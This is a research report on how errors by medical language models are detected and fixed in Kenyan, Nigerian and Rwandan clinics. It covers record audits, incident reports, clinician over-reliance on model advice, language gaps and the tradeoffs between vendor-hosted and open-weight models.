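# Who catches safety failures when medical language models are used in low-resource health systems

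## Medical language models in low-resource clinics and the two ways of running them

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Its output depends on the prompt, the text it receives, which usually combines standing instructions with the details of the case. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the wording alone gives readers little warning of an error.

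Clinics and health programmes in Kenya, Nigeria, India and Rwanda have begun to use or test medical language models in patient care, mostly as clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health worker about a particular patient. Some of that advice is bad, and whether anyone notices, finds out why and fixes it depends on who works in the clinic and who controls the model.

### What the models do, and for whom

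One use is to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how this works at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. When the clinician finishes a field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

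Community health workers often cannot count on a smartphone or a stable network. In Nigeria, they can call a toll-free number from a basic phone and hear guidance from OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) from PATH, a global health non-profit. Grand Challenges' *A Large Language Model (LLM) Tool to Support Frontline Health Workers* describes a plan by EHA Clinics, a Nigerian organisation, to have a model give the second opinion that a reviewing physician would give after hearing the worker's report.

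Models can also answer questions that patients send by text message, either by drafting a reply for a health worker to approve or by replying directly. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) tested something similar to drafting. In their study, 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answered health questions with and without ChatGPT's help, and clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate and complete. When the model replies directly, no trained person sees the reply before the patient acts on it.

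Few of the health workers who read a model's advice are doctors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers deliver much of primary care. They have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised internship, and they see everything from infant fevers to chest pain. Nigeria has roughly 30,000 primary health centres, staffed mostly by community health extension workers. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than one such worker for every 5,000 patients. A rural nurse may treat more than 70 patients a day with little supervision, according to *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026).

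The shortage of doctors is the main argument for putting a model in these clinics. It also means the person best able to spot a bad answer is usually not in the clinic.

### Two arrangements, and some mixtures

In a vendor-managed service, the model runs on the servers of its supplier or a contractor, and the clinic never holds a copy. The clinic's software sends the patient's details over the internet and gets text back. Penda's tool works this way. Agweyu and colleagues explain that it calls GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish, under a commercial licence. The supplier maintains the machines and decides when to change or retire a version. An operator that suspects a fault in the model can complain or switch to another model, but it cannot inspect the model's internals.

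An open-weight model is one whose parameters others can download, run and change. A local team can adapt it by training it further on local records or a local language, writing new prompts, adding national guidelines for the software to consult, or compressing the model to fit a small computer. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, is about the size that could run on a server in the clinic or, after compression, on a cheap Android phone. That would suit health centres without reliable internet. The team's copy changes only when the team changes it. The team is also responsible for any fault its changes introduce, and the original developer may not know the clinic exists.

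Real deployments often mix the two. Penda rents OpenAI's model but writes its own prompt, which contains a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's setting and worked examples of red, yellow and green cases. A bad alert may come from the model, the prompt or the interaction between them. An open-weight model can also run on a contractor's servers, as when Gabriel and colleagues ran their Llama models through the hosting company Groq. Day to day, this is a vendor-managed service that depends on a connection and someone else's machines. But the contractor did not train the model, and a dissatisfied customer can take the same weights elsewhere.

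### The parties

The patient bears the harm when advice is wrong. The health worker reads the advice and remains accountable for what follows. The operator is the organisation that runs the clinics or the patient service. The integrator is the firm or team that builds the model into the medical record or messaging system, and the developer is the organisation that trained the model. A regulator is the public authority that decides which medical products need approval and monitoring. A funder pays for some or all of the work.

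In the Kenyan trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran, Penda was the operator, the medical records company EasyClinic the integrator, OpenAI the developer and the Gates Foundation the funder. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, determined that the tool fell outside its scope. PATH describes regulatory frameworks for such tools in poorer countries as often limited or absent.

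Roles can also overlap. OpenAI paid for the Penda study by Korom and colleagues and took part in its analysis. The Borgen Project reports that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are putting US$50 million into AI tools for 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda, through a programme that allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) calls Horizon 1000. Some integrators, by contrast, are very small. Gabriel and colleagues disclose that a single founder built the decision-support platform that 19 Nigerian health centres used in April 2026, so the integrator has only one person to investigate failures.

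### What can go wrong

A safety failure is a model output, or a fault in how the system delivers it, that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. A safety failure becomes an incident once someone notices and records it. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not.

The most obvious kind of safety failure is wrong or missing advice. Korom and colleagues report a visit in Nairobi in which a patient in the first trimester of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and the model did not suggest a safer alternative. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that reviewers of Kenyan patient records also found outputs that were themselves harmful.

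Other advice would be sound in a better-equipped hospital but doesn't suit a low-resource clinic. In an Indian telemedicine study that PATH describes, clinicians who used a model diagnosed more accurately than those who didn't, but were worse at recommending tests and referrals. Some of the model's suggestions reflected ideal standards of care that rural India could not meet. Penda's clinicians asked for a tool that took account of which drugs were available locally and followed Kenyan guidelines more closely.

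A model may also do worse in the language that health workers speak. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, measured this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. At their request, 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts recorded 7,143 typical cases and questions in Kinyarwanda. Local nurses rejected 1,534 for missing information, poor structure or bad sound. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered most of the remaining 5,609, and so did five models. For a random sample of 524 questions, senior doctors then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context.

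In English, Google's Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, came last of the five with 3.99. Every model outscored the local clinicians, though the scorers appear to have favoured long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. On 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, and Meditron's answers were unusable.

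The average drop of 0.15 probably understates the problem in daily use, because a small average drop can include a few dangerous answers. Linguists had also corrected every transcript before the models received it, so the test excluded speech recognition errors. PATH reports one such error from field testing in India. A health worker asked a pregnancy chatbot about vomiting, using the Telugu word *vanthulu*, but the speech software transcribed it as *panthulu*, and the chatbot replied about vaginal discharge.

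The Rwandan scores are also weak evidence for comparing the two arrangements. Four of the five models ran on hosted services. Only Meditron ran under local control, on machines that the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda rented from Google, and Rutunda and colleagues report no attempt to adapt it to Kinyarwanda. The newest of the five models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

The language gap also appears outside Rwanda. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a preprint that covers English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, reports worse performance in the less common languages across four clinical tasks. In glaucoma diagnosis, accuracy fell from 50.7 to 32.7 percent. A measure of the models' own confidence was nearly useless for flagging doubtful answers for a human to check, scoring between 0.41 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

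A model's good advice may also never reach the clinician. Korom and colleagues describe an infant who came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen and died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and reassessment of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because in those first weeks red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen and the software did not yet track whether clinicians acknowledged them.

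Gabriel and colleagues found a related fault in a laboratory test. They gave six models 200 synthetic Nigerian fever cases and asked them to label each one "refer now", "refer today" or "treat here". Two open-weight models on Groq's servers, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, left out the label in nearly every reply, so the software had no label to read. A sample of those replies contained reasonable clinical thinking, and the models may have missed the label because the test cut each reply off at 150 tokens (word fragments). Both models still earned a perfect safety score, because the score counted only emergencies that a model had labelled "treat here". A monitoring system with the same rule would rate a tool as safe even if it never produced a label.

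### Six steps from failure to repair

Catching a failure takes six steps, and the process can stall at any of them.

1. Someone notices that an output was wrong, or that an expected one never came.
2. Someone records it, with enough detail for another person to reconstruct the event: the notes the model received, its reply, and the versions of the model and prompt.
3. Someone traces the cause, which may lie in the model, the prompt, the record software, the network or the notes themselves.
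4. Someone with the authority to do so decides on a fix.
5. The operator, integrator or supplier delivers the fix to every site that has the fault.
6. Someone checks that the fix worked and broke nothing else.

In early 2025, Penda staff who sat in with clinicians at every clinic noticed that the model's advice was arriving late, a problem that testing before launch had missed. The delay had grown with the number of simultaneous calls to the model. After Penda reworked the code, replies took less than three seconds on average. Penda's record system runs in the cloud, so one change could serve every clinic. An operator running a separate copy of a model on a computer in each clinic would have had to update the machines one by one.

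Anyone in the room could see that fault, but noticing a wrong dose in a confident paragraph requires knowing the right one, and paying people with that knowledge to read the answers is expensive. In the Rwandan benchmark, generating an answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, while Rutunda and colleagues paid doctors US$9.17 per assessment to score answers. The researchers calculate that even at a tenth of that fee, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than US$13 million a year. For most answers, then, only the health worker who asked the question is in a position to notice a mistake.

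## What health workers catch when a model gives bad advice

Under either arrangement, the first safeguard against a bad answer is usually the health worker who reads it and can overrule it. This protects patients only if workers reject bad advice more often than good advice, and studies from Kenya and Nigeria suggest they are not very good at this. Nearly all the evidence comes from vendor-hosted models.

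### Harmful advice in Kenyan patient records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* has the most detailed count from real visits. It covers an earlier version of Penda's tool, before the coloured alerts. The clinician pressed a button to ask for advice, and GPT-4o returned several paragraphs on diagnosis, tests and treatment. From July to September 2024, clinicians at Penda's 16 clinics used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. The researchers drew a random sample of these visits that matched their mix of ages, and a panel of 30 Kenyan doctors read 1,469 records, including the clinician's original notes, the model's reply and the final notes. A second doctor independently read a tenth of the records.

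The panel counted advice as harmful if it contained a wrong diagnosis, left out a critical alternative, recommended an unsuitable drug, dose or test, did not fit the local context, or raised some other safety concern. As with any safety failure, the advice counted even if the patient was not hurt.

By that standard, 115 visits (7.8 percent) included harmful advice, and the panel rated 37 as major concerns. The most common problem was unsuitable drugs (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a critical diagnosis (37). The clinician appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. In the other 48 visits, the clinician did not act on the harmful advice.

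Clinicians caught at most those 48 cases (42 percent), and they may have blocked some of them by chance, because they often ignored the model's advice regardless of its content. In 917 of the 1,469 visits (62 percent), they changed nothing in response to the advice. If they had ignored harmful advice at the same rate, they would have blocked more of it than they did.

The researchers conclude that clinicians acted on 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. In 118 visits, the model's advice removed a risk that was present in the clinician's own notes, completely in 67 and partly in 51. In 362 others, the clinician kept a risky plan even though the model had offered helpful guidance. The 22 percent figure seems to include some visits in which the model offered nothing useful. Excluding those visits raises it only to about 25 percent.

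The 58 percent figure is probably too harsh on the clinicians. When the researchers reviewed the major cases again, they found that many were judgement calls. In most, the model had left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who then left the plan unchanged appeared to have followed harmful advice, even though the mistake was already in the plan. One panel member gave 10 of the 37 major ratings. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients concerned and found no resulting harm.

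Most of the harmful replies would have looked sound to the person reading them. The panel rated 1,455 of the 1,469 replies as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies were among them. Other mistakes were much easier to spot. The model once read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, which the clinician could recognize as an error without a specialist's help.

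Clinicians also recorded very few complaints. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* follows the same tool from February to October 2024 and counts 56,050 uses. Clinicians gave feedback on 31 percent of them, and 99.5 percent of that feedback was positive, so there were fewer than 100 negative ratings in eight months. If 7.8 percent of all replies were harmful, that would be more than 4,000 harmful replies. This comparison is rough because the panel looked at only one of the tool's four prompts and at three of those months, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Penda did not advertise for panel members until 30 January 2025, so any failure that only the panel noticed had gone unnoticed for at least four months.

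### Two plans for each patient in Kano

Between January and May 2025, EHA Clinics tested its plan to have a model give health workers second opinions. The test involved 660 patients at two clinics in Kano (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who wrote a care plan, sent it to the model and then revised it or left it unchanged. A doctor then assessed the patient afresh and provided the treatment, so the health workers' plans never affected anyone's care.

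Afterwards the doctor rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which one came after the model's feedback. A software fault spoiled the random order of the plans in the first weeks, so the ratings come from the 491 patients who enrolled after the researchers fixed it. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

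The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, the version dated 12 September 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register their trials. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists it as GPT-4, but the registry is more likely to be right because it gives the exact version. Both are now old, vendor-hosted models.

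The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each one with the doctor's plan. In that comparison, 53 percent of the recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Workers followed 34 percent of all the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58 percent brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

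The average hides some differences. Dividing the number of recommendations that workers followed by the number that the model made gives these rates:

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the doctor's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
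| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

Workers were fairly good at judging what to tell patients and had some success with prescriptions, but they could hardly tell good advice from bad on laboratory tests. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, however, because doctors had ordered the blood test for only four of the 49 patients whose results showed anaemia.

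The doctors' ratings changed very little. They found an error in 64 percent of the plans workers wrote alone, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the model's help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing medication became slightly less common (down 2.5 points from 38 percent), but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The laboratory results were also mixed. With the model's help, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative. They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and one of each came back positive.

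The workers were much happier with the model, reporting after 95 percent of visits that it had helped them provide better care. They reported an error in only 0.5 percent of visits, or about three. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that the model's responses had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that having to write an explanation for each error deterred workers from reporting the ones they noticed.

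### Why academic reviewers were more impressed

Three academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also compared the plans for 59 of the patients. They had more training than the on-site doctors but worked only from written notes and test results. In their ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by about 16 points, from 63 percent, when workers had the model's help. In the on-site doctors' ratings of the same patients, it fell by less than four points, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the figures don't describe the average patient.

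Much of the disagreement seems to be about high blood pressure. EHA's prompt instructed the model to treat it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. But in a sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues publish, the model addressed it first for a patient with a joint problem and a reading of 163/107. It recommended measuring the pressure again and, if it stayed high, treating it before starting the painkiller naproxen.

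A plan that deals with such a reading looks better on paper than one that doesn't, and the academic doctors, who may know more about the long-term risks, may have been right to reward it. The on-site doctors had met the patients, and may have thought that the extra treatment would not last or that the patient had come about something more pressing. The study can't show which group was right.

Reviewers who work from notes also can't see what the health worker failed to ask or write down, and the model lacks the same information. To measure the effect of these gaps, the researchers replaced the worker's account of the patient with the doctor's and ran the model again. Its recommendations on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's. Incomplete notes therefore explain only part of the bad advice.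 Health workers are a poor safeguard against that part, because they would have to notice that the advice overlooks a symptom they missed themselves.

The Kenyan panel also worked from notes, so the counts of 115 and 118 are both less certain than they look. The panel probably missed some harmful advice that resulted from something the clinician never recorded, and it may have given the model credit for changes that would have done patients little good.

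### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two effects from older research on automation: people act on incorrect advice, and they overlook problems the system failed to flag. At Penda, a green signal on a dangerous plan could lead a health worker to overlook the danger.

Clinic records cannot show how much harm the advice itself did, because nobody knows what the clinician would have done without it. Experiments can estimate this better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could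 choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Doctors with the sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These scores appear to average all six cases, so the difference on the three with planted errors may have been about twice as large. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

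The trial had no group working without a model, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes a comparison with no advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with suggestions from a system built on GPT-4o and some without. The system generated suggestions even when they were hidden from the doctor, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion.

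When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence of over-reliance. But it suggests that many people who seem to follow bad advice would have been wrong without it. The Kenyan figure of 58 percent has no such baseline for comparison.

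The best evidence involving an open-weight model comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer questions, then showed them an answer from Meta's Llama-4 Scout with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

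The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the drop. The result still matters for local adaptation because many teams would give the model national guidelines to consult. If the model misreads a guideline and cites it, the health worker may trust the wrong answer more than if it had cited nothing. Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from bad advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

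These participants were all doctors. Clinical officers and community health workers have less training, and an experiment with mammograms suggests that bad advice misleads less experienced readers more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and no language model was involved, so the exact figures won't carry over to a clinic in Kano. The pattern of less experienced staff being misled more often probably will, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

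Health workers do not always over-rely on models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in live care in which a classifier could not tell whether doctors' notes came from consultations assisted by a chatbot. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot. But the comparison covered all of its output together, so doctors could have ignored most suggestions and still accepted a dangerous one.

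### What makes an error harder to catch

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure alone made people depend more on automation in some experiments and less in others. None of the experiments above reproduces the workload of a rural nurse who sees 70 patients in a day. At the Kano model's rate of 3.8 recommendations per patient, that nurse would have more than 260 to judge.

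Health workers who see too many unimportant suggestions may stop reading them properly and dismiss important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. At Penda, clinicians trusted the early tool less because it recommended unavailable drugs or tests, and the record review suggests that this is partly why so much good advice went unused. In Kano, 44 percent of the workers found the responses too long. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department where clinicians' use of the model declined steadily over four weeks, although fatigue may not have been the reason. At Penda, however, use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months.

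Alert fatigue and automation bias are both hard to fix because they have opposite effects on how much clinicians rely on the model. A clinician who ignores every alert won't be misled by the model's mistakes, but also won't benefit from it or report its errors. Showing fewer alerts should make clinicians pay more attention to those that remain, including any that are wrong.

A health worker who doubts an answer would normally ask someone more senior. In Kano, the workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77 percent of the patients to a doctor. Elsewhere in Nigeria that is often impossible because few primary care patients see a doctor (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*). Where the model has replaced the senior colleague, the worker has no one to ask about the model's advice.

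A test can sometimes settle the matter instead. If the model's advice casts doubt on a malaria diagnosis, a rapid test will usually show whether the diagnosis is right. But the Kano prompt lists only seven available tests and no imaging, and tests are little help with the problems the Kenyan panel found most often, unsuitable drugs and missing diagnoses. According to the prompt, patients also rarely return, so a worker who accepts bad advice may never learn the outcome.

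The exchange between worker and model can go wrong even where a test exists. In one Kano case, the health worker had planned a malaria test, and the model advised confirming a positive result before starting treatment. The worker then deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was right, but only by luck. Because the model's advice was sound, anyone checking its replies for errors would have missed the case.

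### The mistakes that models catch

Health workers also make mistakes, and the same tools catch some of them. The Kenyan panel found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, nearly five times the number of visits with harmful advice from the model. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, the model's help corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones wrong. Penda designed the later version of its tool as a safety net for clinicians' errors, and Korom and colleagues report that clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. *Editor's Pick*, a research commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that these reductions may be inflated, because the error rate without the tool was unusually high and the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way.

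The results from Kano give less support, because the on-site doctors there saw almost no change in the number of plans with errors. In the later Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool endangered patients, but they also found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

On this evidence, a clinic could reasonably decide that it is better off with a model. It would still need a way to find the model's mistakes, and a falling error rate can hide them. Managers who saw only the overall improvement in the Kenyan sample would have had no reason to look for the 67 patients whose final notes contained harmful advice, and their clinicians had mostly not noticed anything to report.

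## What clinics find through incident reports, record audits and trials

Clinicians can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, so an operator that wants to know about those has to look for them. Penda Health is the best documented example of an operator doing this. All of its evidence comes from using a vendor-managed service, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much of it comes from the 2025 quality study by Korom and colleagues, which covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded that study, and seven of its 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Both organisations had an interest in good results, but the study contains plenty of evidence about what Penda's methods missed.

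During the study, 57 clinicians could see the model's alerts. For another 49, the model checked their notes and the system stored its replies without showing them.

### Twelve reports in ten weeks

Since 2020, any Penda employee has been able to file a patient safety report, and the clinical quality team reviews every one. This is spontaneous reporting, surveillance that relies on people choosing to report a suspected harm. Reports often come from the customer service team after a patient has come to harm, and staff can also report near misses.

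In the ten weeks of the study, staff filed 12 reports. Reviewers then compared each case with what the model had produced at the time:

| What the review found | Clinician could see alerts | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm | 3 | 3 |
| The model failed to suggest a safer alternative | 3 | 0 |
| The visit or its notes were too incomplete for the model to help | 1 | 2 |

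Two of the patients died. One was the infant with low oxygen who came in while red alerts were not reliably appearing on the screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group whose alerts were hidden. The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

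They found no case in which the model's advice had created a new risk. That is mildly reassuring, but there were only 12 reports in 39,849 visits, or about one in 3,300, and other evidence from the same study suggests that staff reported very few of the errors that occurred.

OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Where clinicians could see the alerts, the doctors judged that the main diagnosis was probably wrong in 23.2 percent of visits and that the clinician had prescribed an unsuitable drug in 52.3 percent. At that rate of misdiagnosis, the 20,589 visits in that group would include nearly 4,800 probable misdiagnoses, while staff filed seven reports.

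UCSF's doubts about the high error rates suggest that the doctors may have been too strict. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if nine in ten of the wrong diagnoses were false alarms, about 480 would be real. Many of the treatment errors would not have seemed like incidents to anyone. The rating guide gave its lowest score to an antibiotic prescribed without a documented reason, and a patient who expected an antibiotic is unlikely to complain about getting one.

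These ratings are also limited as a check on the model because the doctors read only the clinicians' notes and knew nothing about the tool. Their ratings could show that clinicians with alerts made fewer errors overall, but the doctors could not identify harmful advice because they never saw any of the tool's advice.

### What clinicians and patients told Penda

Clinicians also clicked a thumbs-down button 1,069 times, or about 150 clicks for each safety report in their group. The button was most useful for following changes over time. In the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the prompts, about 13 percent of ratings were negative. After that, the weekly figure stayed between 4 and 7 percent, so a sudden jump would have been easy to see. But clinicians left 87.5 percent of the 155,450 responses unrated, and a click doesn't show what was wrong.

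An anonymous survey at the end of the rollout produced more useful detail. One clinician complained that the model raised a red alert about injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting everything. Another reported problems with its advice on meningitis, heart attack and dangerously high blood pressure. An integrator can act on comments like these, but only 36 of the 57 clinicians answered, and an operator that waits until the end of a rollout to ask may leave such faults in place for months.

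Penda's call centre phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. It reached about 39 percent of them. Of those, 3.8 percent were no better when the clinician had seen the alerts, compared with 4.3 percent when the alerts were hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 61 percent who weren't reached matter more than this difference, because the calls are likely to miss patients who have gone into hospital or died.

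Patients' answers in follow-up calls can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues compared these answers with doctors' ratings and found that patients who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only suitable ones). Patients seem to have judged the visit partly by whether they left with medicine. A clinic that used these calls to compare two models might therefore prefer the one that let more needless prescriptions through.

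### What the logs showed, and what they left out

Penda's managers could look up what the model received, what it replied and what the clinician finally wrote for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They summarized these records as the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red.

Penda got a baseline for that rate by running the tool silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians. In the first month, the rate was 35 to 40 percent whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so showing them made little difference. Penda could not tell from the rate alone whether clinicians had missed the alerts, left them unread, or disagreed with them.

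Sitting in with clinicians showed that slow replies were part of the explanation. Testing had missed them because a test with a few users could not reproduce the conditions in 15 busy clinics. It had caught other faults, including one in which dismissing a red alert triggered a new check of half-written notes and often another red alert.

Staff who coached the clinicians found another cause. Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an instant alert would have come too late. After Penda fixed the software and pressed clinicians to use the tool, the rate fell to 20 percent where alerts were visible and stayed at about 40 percent where they were hidden.

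A log of the model's output is not enough. In the case of the infant who died, the log contained the right warnings but no record of whether they had reached the clinician.

A more basic weakness of the left-in-red rate is that it measures whether clinicians cleared the model's red alerts, not whether the alerts were right. The rate gets worse when a clinician sensibly ignores a wrong alert, and it doesn't change when the model misses a danger. The doctors' ratings suggest that the model missed many errors. They found a treatment error in 33.6 percent of visits whose treatment plan had ended on green. This was about half the rate for visits that ended on red (68.1 percent), so the colours did help distinguish better treatment plans from worse ones. They were almost no help for laboratory tests and other investigations, where doctors found errors in 30.7 percent of the green visits and 29.4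 percent of the red ones.

Penda also told clinicians how often they left alerts red and how they ranked against colleagues. This probably led them to act on more good advice, but it may also have made them more reluctant to overrule a bad alert.

### Two audits of one tool

Record audits, in which clinicians review a sample of patient records for errors, find bad advice more directly. Two audits of Penda's earlier tool, which clinicians had to press a button to consult, produced very different results.

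Soon after the launch in February 2024, Penda's quality team scored the model's replies in 100 randomly chosen cases on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one visit had too few notes to judge. They rated no reply as unsafe, which gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further. A year later, doctors from outside the company began the review of 1,469 records reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They found harmful advice in 7.8 percent of visits.

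Luck is a very poor explanation for the difference. If 7.8 percent of replies were harmful, the chance of 100 harmless replies in a row would be 0.922^100, or about 3 in 10,000.

A difference in definition could explain much more of it. Penda's written standard was fairly strict, since unnecessary tests, an inappropriate diagnosis or an unsuitable treatment could all earn a 1. But the team gave each reply a single overall score, so several paragraphs of good advice with one wrong drug might well have received a 3 or a 4. The later panel answered a separate question about whether the reply contained anything harmful, and it also counted failures to mention a critical diagnosis.

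Suppose Penda's team would have given a 1 only to failures that the panel would call a major concern. The panel found 37 of those, or 2.5 percent of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 usable cases is about 8 percent. Excluding the ten major ratings that came from a single panel member raises it to about 16 percent. The two audits would then not be hard to reconcile, especially as many of the major ratings turned out to be judgement calls.

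The reviewers also differed in how independent they were of Penda. Penda's quality team was judging a tool that its own organisation had built and wanted to use, which may have made the team more forgiving. The later panel of 30 doctors was more independent, but Penda's human resources department chose them from 162 applicants, and two of the four doctors who set the reference answers for their training worked for Penda.

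The period may also have mattered, because the first audit may have covered an older model. The panel's records date from July to September 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only that May. The panel also read only the longest of the tool's four types of reply, which had the most room for a mistake.

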